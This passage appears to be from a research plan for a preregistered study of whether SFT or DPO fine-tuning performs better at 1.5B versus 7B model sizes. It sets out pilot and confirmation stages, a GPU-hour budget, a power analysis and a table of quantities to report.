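SFT and DPO are a good pair to test again, because their reversal is plausible but wasn't statistically significant after correcting for ten pairs. At Li's price, 500 GPU-hours cost $1,500. The two methods take similar amounts of time to train, so a practical margin of 2 points is reasonable.

1. Fix the claim in writing before training: SFT beats DPO at 1.5B, and DPO beats SFT at 7B. Also fix the margin, the primary metric (strict match, with a prompt that states the required format) and a repaired version of flexible extraction as the secondary metric.
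2. Use 1.5B and 7B as the ends and hold out 3B to check the trend. Train with LoRA at all three sizes, so that the training technique doesn't change with scale.
3. Tune both methods with the same number of random trials at every size, on 1,000 problems set aside from the training data.
4. Run a pilot with three new seeds per method at each size and test the models on the set-aside problems in ten templates. The pilot estimates the noise from seeds and templates, and shows whether the seeds take effect and whether the 3B scores are still near the floor.
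5. Recalculate the number of runs from the pilot, then freeze the plan.
6. Run the confirmation with fresh seeds, ten new templates and the 1,319 untouched test problems. Only these runs count towards the verdict.

Wang and Kanamori's study is a good example of moving from pilot to confirmation. After the 80M results, they committed to comparing 8 and 16 passes, tested this at 520M with six seeds, and repeated the test with six new ones. The advantage of 8 passes was 0.524 nats the first time and 0.509 the second, and 8 passes did better in all twelve pairs of runs.

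The next table shows the compute needed, based on Li's training times and an assumed evaluation time of 10 minutes at the two smaller sizes and 30 minutes at 7B, which is within the range Li reports.

| Stage | Per method at 1.5B | At 3B | At 7B | GPU-hours, both methods |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tuning trials | 8 | 8 | 8 | 113 |
| Pilot runs | 3 | 3 | 3 | 87 |
| Confirmation runs | 16 | 8 | 8 | 264 |
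| Reserve | | | | 36 |

For planning, we assume a standard deviation of 2 points across seeds, a template effect of 2 points per method, and disagreement on 20% of the problems at 1.5B and 10% at 7B. The standard error of the gap is then about 1.7 points at 1.5B and 1.6 points at 7B. If the true gap is 5 points at both scales, in opposite directions, the study has about an 85% chance of establishing the reversal. Any gap that passes the test would also exceed the 2-point margin.

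These runs are less suitable for showing that the order is stable. One method would need a true lead of about 3 points at both sizes for the runs to have a good chance of showing this. If the methods are nearly equal, the result will probably be undecided.

The spread at 7B is the biggest uncertainty in the plan. After a pilot with three runs per method, the true spread could still be anywhere from 0.6 to 2.9 times the estimate. If it is 3 points instead of 2, the chance of success falls to about 75%. Restoring that chance would take 18 runs per method at 7B instead of 8, and about 215 more GPU-hours, which is far more than the reserve. The researchers would have to find more money or accept the lower chance, and they should decide which before the confirmation starts.

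The 3B models provide only a rough check, because their gap would have to lie about 4 points off the line between the smallest and largest sizes to differ significantly from it. If the 3B scores in the pilot still mainly reflect format failures, the researchers should drop that size and make no claim about the shape of the trend or the size at which the methods cross.

The report should show the same quantities at every size, including the ones nobody measured. In the table below, the OXRL columns use the repaired 1.5B runs, except for the flexible score, which predates the repair. OXRL's standard error leaves out template noise.

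| To report for SFT − DPO | OXRL, 1.5B | OXRL, 7B | New study, 1.5B | New study, 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training technique | full fine-tuning | LoRA | LoRA | LoRA |
| Tuning trials per method | none | none | 8 | 8 |
| Independent runs per method | 3 | 1 | 16 | 8 |
| Prompt templates | 1 | 1 | 10 | 10 |
| Spread between seeds (points) | 1.5 | unknown | from the runs | from the runs |
| Gap, strict match | +5.3 | −7.4 | result | result |
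| Gap, flexible extraction | +5.8 | −4.7 | result | result |
| Standard error of the strict gap | 2.3 | unknown | about 1.7 expected | about 1.6 expected |
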